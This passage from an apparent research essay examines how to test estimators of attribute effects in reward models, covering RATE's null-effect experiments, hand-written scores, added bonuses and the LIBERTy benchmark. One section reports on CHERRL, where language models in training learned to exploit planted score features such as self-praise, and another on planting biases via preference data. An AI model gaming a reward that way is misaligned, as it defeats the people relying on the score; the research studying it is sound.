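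The samples show that failed rewrites don't fully explain RATE's advantage over the other estimators. ArmoRM's scores for the ten reviews give a naive estimate of −0.020, a single-rewrite estimate of −0.004 and a RATE estimate of 0.001. GPT-4o changed these texts, and the changes affected the scores. In the review that begins "Imagine that you aer asked", it changed the first word to "Picture" and then back to "Imagine", and fixed the typos in the process. The original scored 0.064, the first rewrite 0.096 and the second 0.095.

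A null effect also makes RATE's assumption about the reward model easier to satisfy. If the opening letter makes no difference to any review, its effect cannot depend on typos or anything else that the rewriter changes. Reber and colleagues point out that there should be no such interaction in this experiment. Its absence makes the result easier to interpret, but means that the experiment does not test how well RATE works when there is an interaction.

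### Length and a sentiment classifier

In the second experiment, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, a small language model that scores how likely a text is to be positive. They reasoned that the classifier should respond only to sentiment, so the effect of length on its output should be close to zero.

Reber and colleagues built a correlation sweep, a series of datasets in which length and positive sentiment are increasingly correlated. They sorted IMDB reviews into four cells by length and sentiment, then sampled from each cell in changing proportions. If $q$ is the share of positive reviews that are long and $N$ is the total number of reviews in a dataset, then the long positive and short negative cells each contribute $qN/2$ reviews, and the other two each contribute $(1 - q)N/2$. They used eleven values of $q$, from 0.50 to 1.00.

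| $q$ | Long positive | Short positive | Long negative | Short negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 |
| 0.75 | 3,430 | 1,143 | 1,143 | 3,430 |
| 0.90 | 4,117 | 456 | 456 | 4,117 |
| 1.00 | 4,574 | 0 | 0 | 4,574 |

At every step, half the reviews are long and half are positive, so only the pairing of the two attributes changes. The counts sum to 9,148, or 9,146 at steps where rounding removes two reviews. Reber and colleagues give the sample size as 9,374 in their main text. The counts exclude reviews whose original or rewritten text was longer than 512 tokens, which may explain the difference.

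If length has no effect, the naive estimate should be $(2q - 1)D$, where $D$ is the gap between the classifier's average scores for positive and negative reviews. It rises from zero at $q = 1/2$ to $D$ at $q = 1$, where every long review is positive and every short one is negative. Comparing only reviews with the same sentiment would normally remove this error, but at $q = 1$ there are no short positive or long negative reviews. The rewrite estimators can still work there because the rewriter generates the missing combinations.

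The naive estimate rose steeply. Both rewrite estimators stayed near zero even when the correlation was strong, but the single-rewrite estimate, unlike RATE's, drifted downwards as the correlation increased.

The direction of the drift suggests that rewriting also makes a review's sentiment clearer. Suppose this adds 0.02 to the score of a positive review and subtracts 0.02 from that of a negative one. The single-rewrite estimator subtracts the rewrite's score when the original is long and adds it when the original is short. At $q = 0.5$ the errors cancel in the average. At $q = 1$ every long review is positive and every short one is negative, so each review contributes an error of −0.02, and the average is off by the same amount. RATE compares two rewrites of the same review, so the error is in both scores and cancels.

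The zero is again an expectation and may not be exact. Reber and colleagues do not name the version of the classifier they used, but a well-documented public one has limitations that would matter here. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, it was fine-tuned on texts of at most 128 tokens, while the experiment allowed up to 512. The classifier also responds to things other than sentiment. According to Microsoft Azure's *distilbert base uncased finetuned sst 2 english*, a copy of the same card, it gives the sentence "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, but only 0.08 when "France" is replaced with "Afghanistan".

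Length might also have real effects that average to zero. A longer positive review contains more praise and a longer negative one more complaints, so lengthening might raise each positive review's score by 0.03 and lower each negative review's score by 0.03. The ATE would then be zero at every step because half the reviews are always positive. But the ATT, which covers only the long reviews, would rise from 0 to 0.03 over the sweep, and the ATU would fall from 0 to −0.03, so zero would be the correct answer throughout the sweep only for the ATE.

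### Helpfulness, where the true effect is unknown

The third experiment applies the same kind of sweep to a real reward model, ArmoRM. It scores responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset with ratings for several attributes. The target attribute is helpfulness and the off-target attribute is complexity. The first dataset has 1,287 responses for each of the four combinations of helpful or unhelpful and complex or simple, or 5,148 in total. By the last step of the sweep, all the helpful responses are complex and all the unhelpful ones are simple.

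The true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's reward is unknown and presumably not zero, so Reber and colleagues checked only whether the estimates stayed the same as the correlation grew. The naive estimate changed a great deal, while RATE's did not.

### What a flat line leaves open

A sweep of this kind contains less information than its eleven points suggest. Changing $q$ does not change the difference that a rewrite estimator calculates for any one response, only how many responses come from each cell. Apart from sampling noise, the estimate at each step is therefore

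$$\hat{\tau}(q) = qA + (1 - q)B,$$

where $A$ is the average difference in the two cells that grow and $B$ the average in the two that shrink. For the length experiment, $A$ covers the long positive and short negative reviews. The whole line depends on just these two numbers, and it is flat whenever they are equal.

An error that is the same for every response adds equally to $A$ and $B$, so it moves the line up or down without tilting it. Errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite can do this too. With the half point of polish in the earlier example, RATE would be half a point too high at every step and the line would be flat. An error that depends only on whether the original was helpful, or only on whether it was complex, would not tilt the line either.

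The HelpSteer samples that Reber and colleagues print suggest that this kind of error is a real possibility. One response, on treatments for anxiety, scored 0.164. When GPT-4o was told to make it less helpful, it reduced the response to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When told to make that more helpful, it wrote a request for more details, which scored 0.040. RATE's difference for this response is −0.007, although the original was much more informative than either rewrite. The first rewrite had removed the information, and GPT-4o could not restore it because it did not see the prompt. The same happened with a list of five hit songs. The unhelpful version named no songs, and the rewrite meant to restore helpfulness only added a friendlier introduction.

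Seven of the eight responses in the main set of samples start out helpful. Their average single-rewrite difference is 0.038, while their average for RATE is almost exactly zero. If the second rewrite often fails to restore what the first one removed, RATE will underestimate the effect for helpful responses. These make up half of every dataset in the sweep, so the line could be flat but too low throughout. However, the single-rewrite figure may include off-target changes, and seven responses are far too few to estimate the size of any underestimate in the full dataset.

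A correct estimator can also produce a tilted line. Reber and colleagues argue that even if the classifier did respond to length, the true ATE should stay the same throughout the sweep. This holds if the effect depends only on a review's sentiment or only on its original length, but it can fail if the effect depends on the combination. Suppose lengthening raises the scores of positive reviews and lowers those of negative ones, by 0.04 if the review was originally short and by only 0.01 if it was long. The true ATE then falls from zero to −0.015 over the sweep, and a correct estimator's estimates would fall with it.

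The first two experiments are stronger than the third in one respect, because their expected effect is zero and so the height of the line matters as well as its slope. An error that depended on the direction of the rewrite would move RATE's estimate away from zero unless a real effect offset it. The typo experiment is therefore some evidence that GPT-4o's rewrites towards vowels and towards consonants are about equally good, as scored by FsfairX.

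That evidence may not carry over to other attributes. A rewriter can change an opening word without altering much else, but making a response more helpful can mean rewriting all of it. In the length experiment, a rewriter that lengthens a text may also add detail or make the style more formal. Those changes may have little effect on a sentiment classifier's score but a larger effect on a reward model's, so an error that doesn't show up in this experiment could be large with ArmoRM.

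### Spurious correlation and the size of an effect

None of the three experiments tests whether RATE recovers a known nonzero effect. An estimator that always returned half the true effect would pass all of them, because it would give zero for the opening letter and for length, and a flat line for helpfulness. RATE doesn't always return zero, since its estimates for several real reward models are clearly nonzero, but no one knows the true sizes of those effects.

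The experiments mainly targeted spurious correlation, and Reber and colleagues list correcting for non-causal correlations among their aims. A null effect is a good choice for that purpose because any large estimate must come from something other than the attribute. The tests do separate the three estimators, since the naive estimate changed with the off-target attribute in every experiment, while the RATE estimate remained stable. The single-rewrite estimate changed with the typos and drifted slightly in the length experiment. The typo result is especially useful because Reber and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the single-rewrite error from the way GPT-4o corrects typos.

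The published abstract includes the broader claim that the experiments show RATE to be "an effective estimator". For nonzero effects, that claim depends on the proof that RATE is unbiased. The experiments only partly test the proof's assumptions about the rewriter and the reward model.

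## Writing a known effect into the score or the training data

Detecting an estimator that halves every real effect requires testing it on a nonzero effect of known size. The surest way to get such an effect is to write the score by hand instead of using a reward model.

### A score with known weights

Take a set of real responses and choose some attributes that a program can detect, such as whether a text contains a list or has more than 200 words. Then define the score as

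$$R(y) = \sum_k \beta_k A_k(y) + \varepsilon.$$

$A_k(y)$ is 1 if the text has attribute $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\beta_k$ is the weight the experimenter gives that attribute, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Adding the target attribute $W$ and changing nothing else raises the score of every text by $\beta_W$, apart from noise. The ATE, the ATT and the ATU therefore all equal $\beta_W$, however strongly the attributes are correlated in the texts. Such data are semi-synthetic, because the texts are real and only the score is artificial.

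Even when the effect is known, changing one attribute can change another. If the attributes come from word lists and "mother" is on both the female list and the family list, adding "mother" to a text can raise the score through both attributes. The effect of female words is still their own weight, but to produce a pair of texts that differ only by that effect, a rewriter has to choose a word like "she", which is on only the female list.

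Researchers used simulated outcomes to test methods for text well before anyone applied such methods to reward models. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, studied how a gender label beside a username affects the popularity of a Reddit comment. They kept the real comments and labels but simulated the popularity scores. The label added exactly 1 point, and the comment's forum also affected the score. As they strengthened the forum's influence, the unadjusted difference between the groups rose from 1.03 to 3.48. Their method, which adjusts for the text with the language model BERT, gave 1.14 or 0.94 at the strongest setting, depending on the formula used for the final estimate.

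Knowing the true effect also exposed some large errors. Adjusting with BERT's standard representation of the text, without training it for the task, gave estimates of about −15 when the true effect was 1. With noisy scores and little confounding, the method of Veitch and colleagues gave 1.50 or 2.07, while the unadjusted difference was almost exactly right at 0.99.

Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, took real Amazon music reviews and simulated whether each one led to a click on the product. A positive review raised the probability of a click by between 8 and 19 percentage points, depending on the setting. Their method missed the true effect by 0.37 points on average, compared with 3.58 for the unadjusted difference. They also built a case in which confounding reversed the sign of the estimate. The true effect was −14.99 points, but adjusting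 only for product type gave +6.29. Their method gave +0.50, which removed most of the spurious positive effect but was still 15.49 points above the true effect.

The formula in that simulation converts a weighted sum into a probability, so the weight does not equal the effect. The same weight for a positive review produced a true effect of 9.92 points without added noise and 8.28 points with noise. Whenever the score is not a simple sum, the experimenter has to calculate the true effect by averaging over the texts.

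Neither simulation would work for testing a rewrite estimator such as RATE. In one, the outcome depends on the forum, and in the other it depends on the reviewer's star rating, but a rewritten review has no star rating of its own. Testing RATE requires an outcome formula that a program can apply to any new text.

### Ten word categories and simulated votes

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, used a formula of this kind. They started with 5,000 Amazon reviews and the number of "helpful" votes each had received. They recorded whether each review contained words from ten categories of LIWC, a word list psychologists developed for analysing text. The categories, which include home, female and netspeak (online slang), were the ten that best predicted the number of votes. Lin and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the real votes, then used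 its predictions plus noise as the new outcome, so the weights were both known and realistic.

Lin and colleagues treated each category in turn as the target. Their estimator predicts the outcome from the target and off-target categories, without rewriting anything. It then corrects the prediction with a weighted average of its errors, giving more weight to reviews whose target value was unexpected. The result is unbiased if either the prediction or the weighting is right. To see how missing information affects the estimator, they gave it two of the nine off-target categories, then three, and so on up to all nine.

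The estimates generally moved closer to the true effects as the number of categories grew. But for netspeak and three other targets, the error did not start to fall until the number of categories had grown from two to about five. Lin and colleagues suggest that the third to fifth categories carried little extra information about the outcome.

The good results with all nine categories are unsurprising because the outcome was a linear function of ten attributes and the estimator fitted a linear model to those same ten. Lin and colleagues describe these as best-case conditions. The results with fewer categories are more useful, since nobody has a complete list of the attributes that affect a real reward model's scores. A researcher who adjusts for two attributes, adds a third and a fourth, and sees the estimate barely change might conclude that no confounding remains. In this experiment, that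 conclusion would have been wrong for four of the targets.

In a harder version, Lin and colleagues replaced the linear formula with a nonlinear one and estimated the effects with small neural networks. The estimates again tended to approach the true effects, but the netspeak estimate began to move away after the sixth category, although its confidence interval still included the true effect. By the ninth category, the other categories predicted netspeak so well that few comparable reviews without it remained. Rewrite estimators avoid this particular problem.

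The paper's printed formula for the naive estimator divides each group's total outcome by the size of the whole dataset instead of the size of the group. If every review had 10 votes and 20% of reviews had the attribute, the formula would give −6, although the difference between the group means is zero. If the naive estimates were calculated this way, their distance from the true effect does not measure confounding.

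Lin and colleagues also tested estimators on Reddit posts by people who took two weight-loss drugs, using the result of a clinical trial of those drugs as the known answer. All of their 95% confidence intervals included both the trial's result and zero, so an estimator that always returned zero would have fitted the evidence too. With a simulated score, the experimenter can keep the noise low enough to separate good estimators from bad ones.

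### What the result depends on

No published test has applied RATE to a hand-written score, but a short calculation shows what such a test would measure. Suppose an estimator compares $n$ pairs of texts and averages the differences in score. Let $y_1^i$ be the text in pair $i$ that is meant to have the target attribute and $y_0^i$ the one that is meant to lack it. The average change in attribute $k$ within the pairs is

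$$D_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[A_k(y_1^i) - A_k(y_0^i)\big].$$

Putting the hand-written score into the estimator gives, apart from noise,

$$\hat{\tau} = \beta_W D_W + \sum_{k \neq W} \beta_k D_k.$$

The first term is the true effect multiplied by $D_W$, how much the pairs actually differ in the target attribute. The second term adds up the leakage from the off-target attributes, multiplying each attribute's average change, $D_k$, by its weight. With perfect pairs, $D_W$ is 1 and every $D_k$ is zero.

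The formula covers the single-rewrite estimator, RATE and the comparison of two opposite rewrites of the same original. These three use the same weights and differ only in which pairs they compare. The formula also covers the naive estimator if $D_k$ is the difference in how common the attribute is between the two groups. In the earlier example with the score $2W - 3T$, $D$ for typos is 0.6 for the naive estimator, 0.3 for the single-rewrite estimator and 0 for RATE. Multiplying by −3 and adding 2 gives the same estimates as before, 0.2, 1.1 and 2.

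Now take a rewriter that is good but imperfect. $D_W$ is 0.9, so one pair in ten fails to show the intended contrast. The texts with the target attribute are more often long, with a $D$ of 0.25 for length, and slightly less often formatted, with a $D$ of −0.1 for format. If the weights are 1 for the target, 0.4 for length and 0.2 for format, the estimate is

$$1 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times (-0.1) = 0.98.$$

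The estimate is close to the true effect of 1 only because two errors nearly cancel. The failed rewrites lower it by 0.10, and the leakage raises it by 0.08. The same rewrites give very different results with a different weight for length.

| Weight of length | True effect | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | −0.12 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.38 | +0.38 |

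When an estimator recovers a planted effect to within 2%, that accuracy depends partly on the weights. An experimenter could choose weights that produce a good result, either deliberately or by luck.

Publishing the values of $D$ is more useful, because anyone can then calculate the error for any weights without rewriting or scoring another text. The values also give a worst case. In the example, if every off-target weight is between $-2$ and $2$, leakage can shift the estimate by at most $2 \times (0.25 + 0.1) = 0.7$.

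If a hand-written score omits formality and a rewriter makes texts more formal, the leakage has no effect on the test result, although a real reward model may well respond to formality. Experimenters could make the weights more realistic by fitting them to a reward model's scores, as Lin and colleagues fitted theirs to votes. This would help with the attributes in the formula but not with those that nobody thought to measure.

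A sum also has no interactions, so RATE cannot fail here as it does when typos lower the score more in texts with the target attribute. An experimenter can test for this failure by adding a term such as $-WT$ to the formula.

Label errors affect the result much as failed rewrites do. Pryzant and colleagues prove that when an imperfect classifier labels the texts and the method adjusts for everything else in them, the estimate shrinks by the sum of two error rates: the share of texts labelled as having the attribute that lack it, and the share labelled as lacking it that have it. If these are 5% and 15% and the effect is the same for every text, the estimate is 80% of the true effect. This factor of 0.8 is $D_W$, the actual difference in the attribute between the two groups. In their experiments, recovering the effect quickly became difficult for any method once label accuracy fell below 80%.

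### Adding a bonus to a real reward model

A hand-written score is much simpler than a reward model. An obvious compromise is to keep the real reward model and add a bonus $b$ to the score of every text in which a program detects the target attribute:

$$R'(x, y) = R(x, y) + b\,A_W(y).$$

The reward model's original attribute effect is still unknown, but the bonus raises it by exactly $b$. The experimenter can run the estimator with and without the bonus and check whether the estimate rises by $b$.

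This seems to combine a known effect with the full complexity of a real reward model. But each pair's difference in score changes only by $b$ times its difference in the target attribute. Averaging over the pairs gives

$$\hat{\tau}' - \hat{\tau} = b\,D_W.$$

The original scores cancel when the experimenter subtracts one estimate from the other, so the test would give the same result for an excellent reward model and for one that produced random numbers. Any bias from the rewriter's changes to length, tone or grammar is equal in both estimates and cancels too. The test shows only whether the rewrites changed the target attribute, which the experimenter could check by running the detector on the texts and counting.

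Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy made such counts before and after rewriting responses. The share with triple spaces between words rose from 0% to 99.2%, and the share that claimed to have just run a search rose from 14.8% to 96.0%. If the originals serve as the versions without the attribute, a 1-point bonus for each attribute would raise its estimated effect by 0.99 for triple spaces and 0.81 for the search claim.

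The bonus can reveal failed rewrites, which Reber and colleagues' vowel experiment could not. $D_W$ for their ten printed reviews is 0.7, so a bonus of 1 point for an opening vowel would have raised RATE's estimate by only 0.7. A null effect exposes off-target changes, which the bonus misses. Adding the bonus to an attribute with a null effect combines the two tests and gives a nonzero effect that is approximately known in a real reward model, since the opening letter should contribute about zero and the bonus contributes exactly $b$.

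Experimenters can also make the method more informative by attaching the bonus to an off-target attribute. If every long text receives $c$ extra points, the true effect of the target attribute stays the same, because length is fixed within a true counterfactual pair. The estimate changes by $c$ times the leakage into length. The experimenter could count this leakage directly too, but only for attributes that a program can detect.

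Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added bonuses for a different purpose. They built CHERRL, an environment for studying how language models learn to exploit faults in a score. One language model grades each response against a list of criteria, and a second checks for a chosen feature, such as praise of the response itself. In the main experiments, they added 0.5 to the score of each response with the feature. They tracked scores with and without the bonus, so they could see when a model in training started earning bonuses while the quality of its responses stalled or fell.

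They did not test any estimator of attribute effects, but their results bear on how to interpret a correct estimate. They tried four features on each of two datasets, always with the same bonus. In six of the eight cases the model learned to exploit the feature, as early as step 68 of training and as late as step 478. In the other two it never did during the experiment. The size of an attribute effect therefore doesn't by itself predict how soon, or whether, a model will learn to exploit it.

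### Finding a planted bias and measuring it

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also planted biases to check whether their search for reward model biases was missing any. They tested only the first step of the search, in which a language model reads several responses to the same prompt along with their scores and proposes attributes that might explain why the scores differ.

They chose three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: opening with a filler such as "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headers, and using lists. Their full method looks for attributes that a reward model favours and a judge disfavours, so they used two copies of one reward model, one as the reward model and the other as the judge. If a response had the attribute, they raised its score by $b$ in the first copy and lowered it by $b$ in the second. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything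 else that might affect them.

For the opening filler, they kept $b$ fixed and varied the noise. The language model could still propose the right attribute when the bonus was very small compared with the noise. Its success depended heavily on how common the attribute was. It found the planted attributes most often when a good share of the responses had them and a good share did not, and it could not propose an attribute that none of the responses contained. Each condition had only ten trials, so the success rates are imprecise. For example, eight successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%.

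The success with a weak signal means that a high success rate is not evidence that the method responds to the size of the planted effect. If the language model proposes the right attribute when the scores contain almost no information about it, the proposal must be based on something else, probably the responses themselves. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy similarly conclude that this step does not strictly propose attributes that separate high scores from low ones. This is not a serious problem for a search, because later steps test each proposal with rewrites.

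Finding a bias and measuring it are different tasks. A method that returned "lists" whether the bonus was 0.1 or 10 would always find the bias but would not measure its size. RATE can measure an attribute's effect, but someone has to name the attribute first. The experiment could also have tested measurement, because the effect of each attribute differs by exactly $2b$ between the two copies of the reward model, and a good estimator's estimates should differ by the same amount. But as with any added bonus, the estimates would actually differ by $2b\,D_W$, which would show only how often the rewriter changed the target attribute.

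### Planting an effect through training

Real reward models learn their attribute effects from preference data. An experimenter can imitate this by altering the data so that the preferred responses tend to have some attribute, then training a reward model on them. The result is a real neural network, with whatever interactions and oddities it picked up in training. The experimenter knows what rule the data followed, but not how much the attribute affects the trained model's scores.

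In one ideal case the two are linked by a formula. Suppose the responses in each pair differ only in the target attribute, and the labels favour the one that has it with probability $p$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in score that fits these labels best is

$$\ln \frac{p}{1 - p},$$

or about 1.1 points if $p$ is 75%. A real reward model may not reach this value, because training is finite and the model starts with tendencies of its own. It may also learn something slightly different from the intended rule, such as counting how often a word appears when the rule concerned only whether it appears. If the responses differ in other ways too, as they nearly always do, the formula no longer gives the effect.

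Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) provide a good example in *Alignment Tampering*, although their subject is how training on preferences can amplify an unwanted bias. They trained a language model to mention "AI" often in its good answers to certain prompts but not in its bad ones. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and each preference pair consisted of the best and worst of four. The keyword appeared only in the preferred answer in 41.21% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%.

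GPT-4.1 chose answers for their quality, and the keyword happened to accompany it. When two responses differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. A reward model that used only the keyword would fit the pairs best with a reward difference of $\ln(41.21/0.12)$, or about 5.8 points. One that used only quality might fit them about as well with a keyword effect of zero. The data do not determine where between these extremes a trained reward model ends up.

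To measure the effect, Hahm and colleagues scored pairs of responses to 1,000 new prompts. The average score was 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it, a difference of 0.61. They repeated the measurement with three types of reward model that other researchers designed to resist spurious features. InfoRM limits how much information about the response the model can use, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds artificial comparisons to the training data.

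| Reward model | With "AI" | Without "AI" | Difference | Difference in standard deviations | Pairs in which "AI" scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.84 | 5.23 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 76.9% |
| InfoRM | 4.00 | 3.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 87.0% |
| WARM | 3.44 | 2.80 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 96.8% |
| RRM | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 62.6% |

The fifth column divides each difference by the standard deviation of that model's scores. On this scale, the effect is more than four times as large in WARM as in RRM. RRM's extra comparisons partly explain its low figure, but the effects in the standard model, InfoRM and WARM still range from 0.36 to 0.66, even though all three started from the same preferences. An experimenter who knew only the rule in the data could not have predicted these numbers.

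The true effect in the standard model may not be 0.61 either. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both responses in each pair from a single prompt, which asked for a neutral response and then a second that used "AI" frequently but was the same in helpfulness, safety, length and so on. The model may not have followed this instruction fully, so the second response could differ from the first in other ways.

There is some evidence that it did. Hahm and colleagues gave the same pairs to four reward models that had not been trained on their data. All four scored the "AI" versions lower on average, and depending on the model, the "AI" version scored higher in only 12.9% to 30.3% of pairs. Hahm and colleagues take this as confirmation that the four models are not biased towards the keyword, which is reasonable. But it also suggests that repeatedly working "AI" into an answer made the answer worse. If so, the versions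 in each pair differ in quality as well as in the keyword. The standard reward model had learned to reward both, so the loss of quality would have lowered its scores for the "AI" versions, and the effect of the keyword alone would be larger than 0.61. One could also argue that awkward repetition is part of mentioning "AI" frequently, in which case 0.61 may be about right.

This ambiguity makes the model a poor test of an estimator's accuracy. If RATE estimated the keyword's effect at 0.4 or 0.9, we couldn't tell whether RATE or the original measurement was closer to the truth. An effect planted through the training data is better suited to a weaker test, such as whether the estimate is higher for a reward model trained on the altered preferences than for one trained on ordinary ones.

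Some attributes allow a stricter test because a program can add or remove them without changing anything else. Two of the attributes that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy studied are of this kind: triple spaces between words, and ending a response with "Hope this helps!" For these, an experimenter can produce exact counterfactual pairs, score them with any reward model, and compare the average difference with an estimate based on a language model's rewrites. The average difference gives the true effect even for a reward model that nobody has altered. However, a language model can also make these edits almost perfectly, so an estimator that passes may still do badly with helpfulness or tone. No program can cleanly change those attributes in an existing text, and comparing a trained model with the true effects, as the LIBERTy benchmark does, requires texts generated from a known causal model.

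## Generating texts from a known causal model

An experimenter who controls how texts are generated can generate each one twice, once with an attribute and once without, to get a counterfactual pair. Scoring both versions with any model then gives the true effect of the attribute on that model's scores, even if no program could edit the attribute cleanly.

### Reviews edited by people

The approach grew out of a dataset in which people wrote the second text in each pair. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built this dataset, *CEBaB*, by having crowdworkers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each worker received a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative, and had to keep everything else the same. The attributes were food, service, ambiance and noise. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible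 lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The dataset holds 15,089 texts, and for 99% of the edits a majority of five workers agreed that the edited attribute had the intended value.

Abraham and colleagues then trained the language model BERT to predict a review's star rating, and used the difference between its predictions for two versions of a review as the true effect. Changing the review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human readers' ratings. When they compared published explanation methods with these effects, a simple baseline did best overall. It replaced the edited review with another real review that had the desired combination of attributes.

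An edited review only approximates the true counterfactual. A crowdworker wrote what they thought the diner would have written, but a diner who really had been served bad lobster might have written more or been harsher about the waiter. The worker has the same task as a rewriter and can make the same kinds of mistakes. The check by five people covers the labels but not the tone, grammar or level of detail, and many of the edits changed a large part of the text.

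Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021), in *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, had already tried to generate text from a process with known effects. They let a hidden variable, such as a patient's income, shift a small language model's word probabilities. This gave them exact control over the strength of the effect but made the text less fluent. When they greatly raised the probabilities of "her", "magic" and "ability", the model continued "The child was known for" with "her ability one ability her magic ability her magic". Their tests also used the text only as evidence about a hidden confounder. The treatment was a separate variable, such as a vitamin deficiency, so they did not need two versions of a text that differ in one attribute.

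### Equations for a job applicant

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces the known effects in a step before the language model writes the text, and does not alter the model's word choices. The benchmark uses structural causal models, which are sets of equations that produce each variable from its causes and random noise. Its three datasets are personal statements for job applications, posts in which patients describe their symptoms, and interviews with nurses about their work.

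For the job applicants, the process first draws gender $G$, race $R$ and age group $A$ at random. It then calculates the other attributes in order. Education $E$ runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), socioeconomic status $S$ from 0 (low) to 2 (high), and volunteering $V$ is 0 or 1:

$$E = \text{round}\big(0.4(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E\big),$$
$$S = \text{round}\big(0.45E + 0.25A + \varepsilon_S\big),$$
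$$V = \text{round}\big(0.2E + 0.3S + \varepsilon_V\big).$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise, and any result outside the scale is set to the nearest end of the scale. Work experience and certificates have similar equations. The last equation combines education, volunteering, certificates and experience into the applicant's quality, which a model has to predict from the statement. Toker and colleagues do not claim that society works this way. The equations don't need to be realistic for their purpose, which is to learn how the attributes affect the model that reads the texts.

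GPT-4o writes each statement from the attribute values, a persona and a template. The persona supplies a job and some personal details, and the template is an outline taken from a real personal statement. The process draws both at random and records them, so they are noise in the same sense as the $\varepsilon$ terms. With 990 personas and 1,235 templates, one combination of attribute values could in principle produce more than a million different statements.

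### Changing one fact about an applicant

One applicant in the dataset is a 41-year-old Black woman with a high school education, a low socioeconomic status and nine years of experience in digital marketing. She has no volunteering or certificates. To find out what her statement would have been if her status were medium, the procedure takes three steps:

1. Fix the noise. Keep her $\varepsilon$ terms, persona and template exactly as they were.
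2. Change the attribute. Set $S$ to 1 and ignore its equation. Her education and age stay the same, because they are causes of her status and not consequences of it.
3. Recalculate and regenerate. Work out again every attribute that depends on status, then have GPT-4o write the statement from the new values. Only volunteering depends directly on status. Its value before rounding rises by 0.3, which was not enough to change it, so she still does no volunteering.

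Both statements describe the same job and include the same story about pausing a family dinner to explain a new testing strategy. The original contains the phrase "Despite coming from a low socioeconomic background". The new version describes a medium background that "has instilled in me a strong work ethic". The true effect for this applicant is a classifier's prediction for the new statement minus its prediction for the original. A reward model could replace the classifier, although Toker and colleagues tested only classifiers.

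In other cases, changing one attribute also changes others. One of the nurses is a man who works in a psychiatric department, and the change is from male to female. The equation for the department includes the term $0.5G$, with $G = 1$ for men, so the change lowers the result by 0.5 before rounding. This is enough to move the nurse to intensive care, and the new interview is with a woman who works there.

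### Why GPT-4o must not choose words at random

Language models usually pick each word at random from several likely candidates. If GPT-4o did this, the second statement would differ from the first because of new random choices as well as the new status. Those choices are not recorded, so nobody could hold them fixed. Toker and colleagues report that choosing words at random often produces an entirely new story even when only one attribute in the prompt has changed. They therefore set the temperature to zero, so that GPT-4o always chooses the most likely word. The persona and template restore the variety that this setting removes.

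They call the resulting counterfactuals "silver". These counterfactuals are exact within the benchmark's artificial world, because GPT-4o is part of the process and the second text is what that process produces from the changed values. They fall short of gold because the process and its texts are synthetic.

A temperature of zero guarantees that the same prompt gives the same text, but a slightly different prompt can still give a text that differs in many ways. For example, the male nurse is called James, while the female nurse has no name. He trained as a registered nurse before becoming a licensed practical nurse, while she trained as a practical nurse from the start. The interviewer asks some questions in a different order. The applicant with medium status mentions leading teams and raising client engagement, neither of which is in the original statement.

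Under the benchmark's definition, all of this is part of the effect of the changed attribute, because the process changed nothing else directly. But under the definition Reber and colleagues use for RATE, a new career history is an off-target change. Random differences of this kind would average out over many pairs, but systematic ones would not, for example if GPT-4o tended to credit higher-status applicants with more achievements.

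The texts also do not always express the intended attribute values. Human annotators found 94.2% of these values overall, but only 84.7% in the job applications. They rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both versions.

### Two measures of success

A classifier with three possible answers gives three probabilities, so each effect is a list of three changes. Toker and colleagues compare the estimated list with the true one in two ways.

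Error distance averages the cosine distance between the two lists (which depends only on their direction), the Euclidean distance between them, and the difference between their lengths. A perfect score is 0. Order-faithfulness compares two changes to the same text, such as a different gender and a different education. For each answer, it checks whether the change estimated to raise the probability more actually does. The score is the share of correct comparisons, so 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5.

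Suppose the true effect is $(-0.5, 0.2, 0.3)$ and an estimator returns half of it. The direction is right, so that distance is 0. The other two distances are both 0.31, so the error distance, the average of the three, is 0.21. If the estimator halves every other effect too, all the comparisons are correct and its order-faithfulness is a perfect 1. Order-faithfulness therefore cannot detect an estimator that shrinks every effect by the same factor. This is also one of the failures that a test with a null effect misses.

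### Matching did better than rewriting

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five classifiers. They trained three of the classifiers, DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5, on the generated data and gave the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, only instructions. The table gives error distance first and order-faithfulness second for four of the methods.

| Method | All data | Job applications | Disease | Violence |
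|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.58 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.51 / 0.63 |
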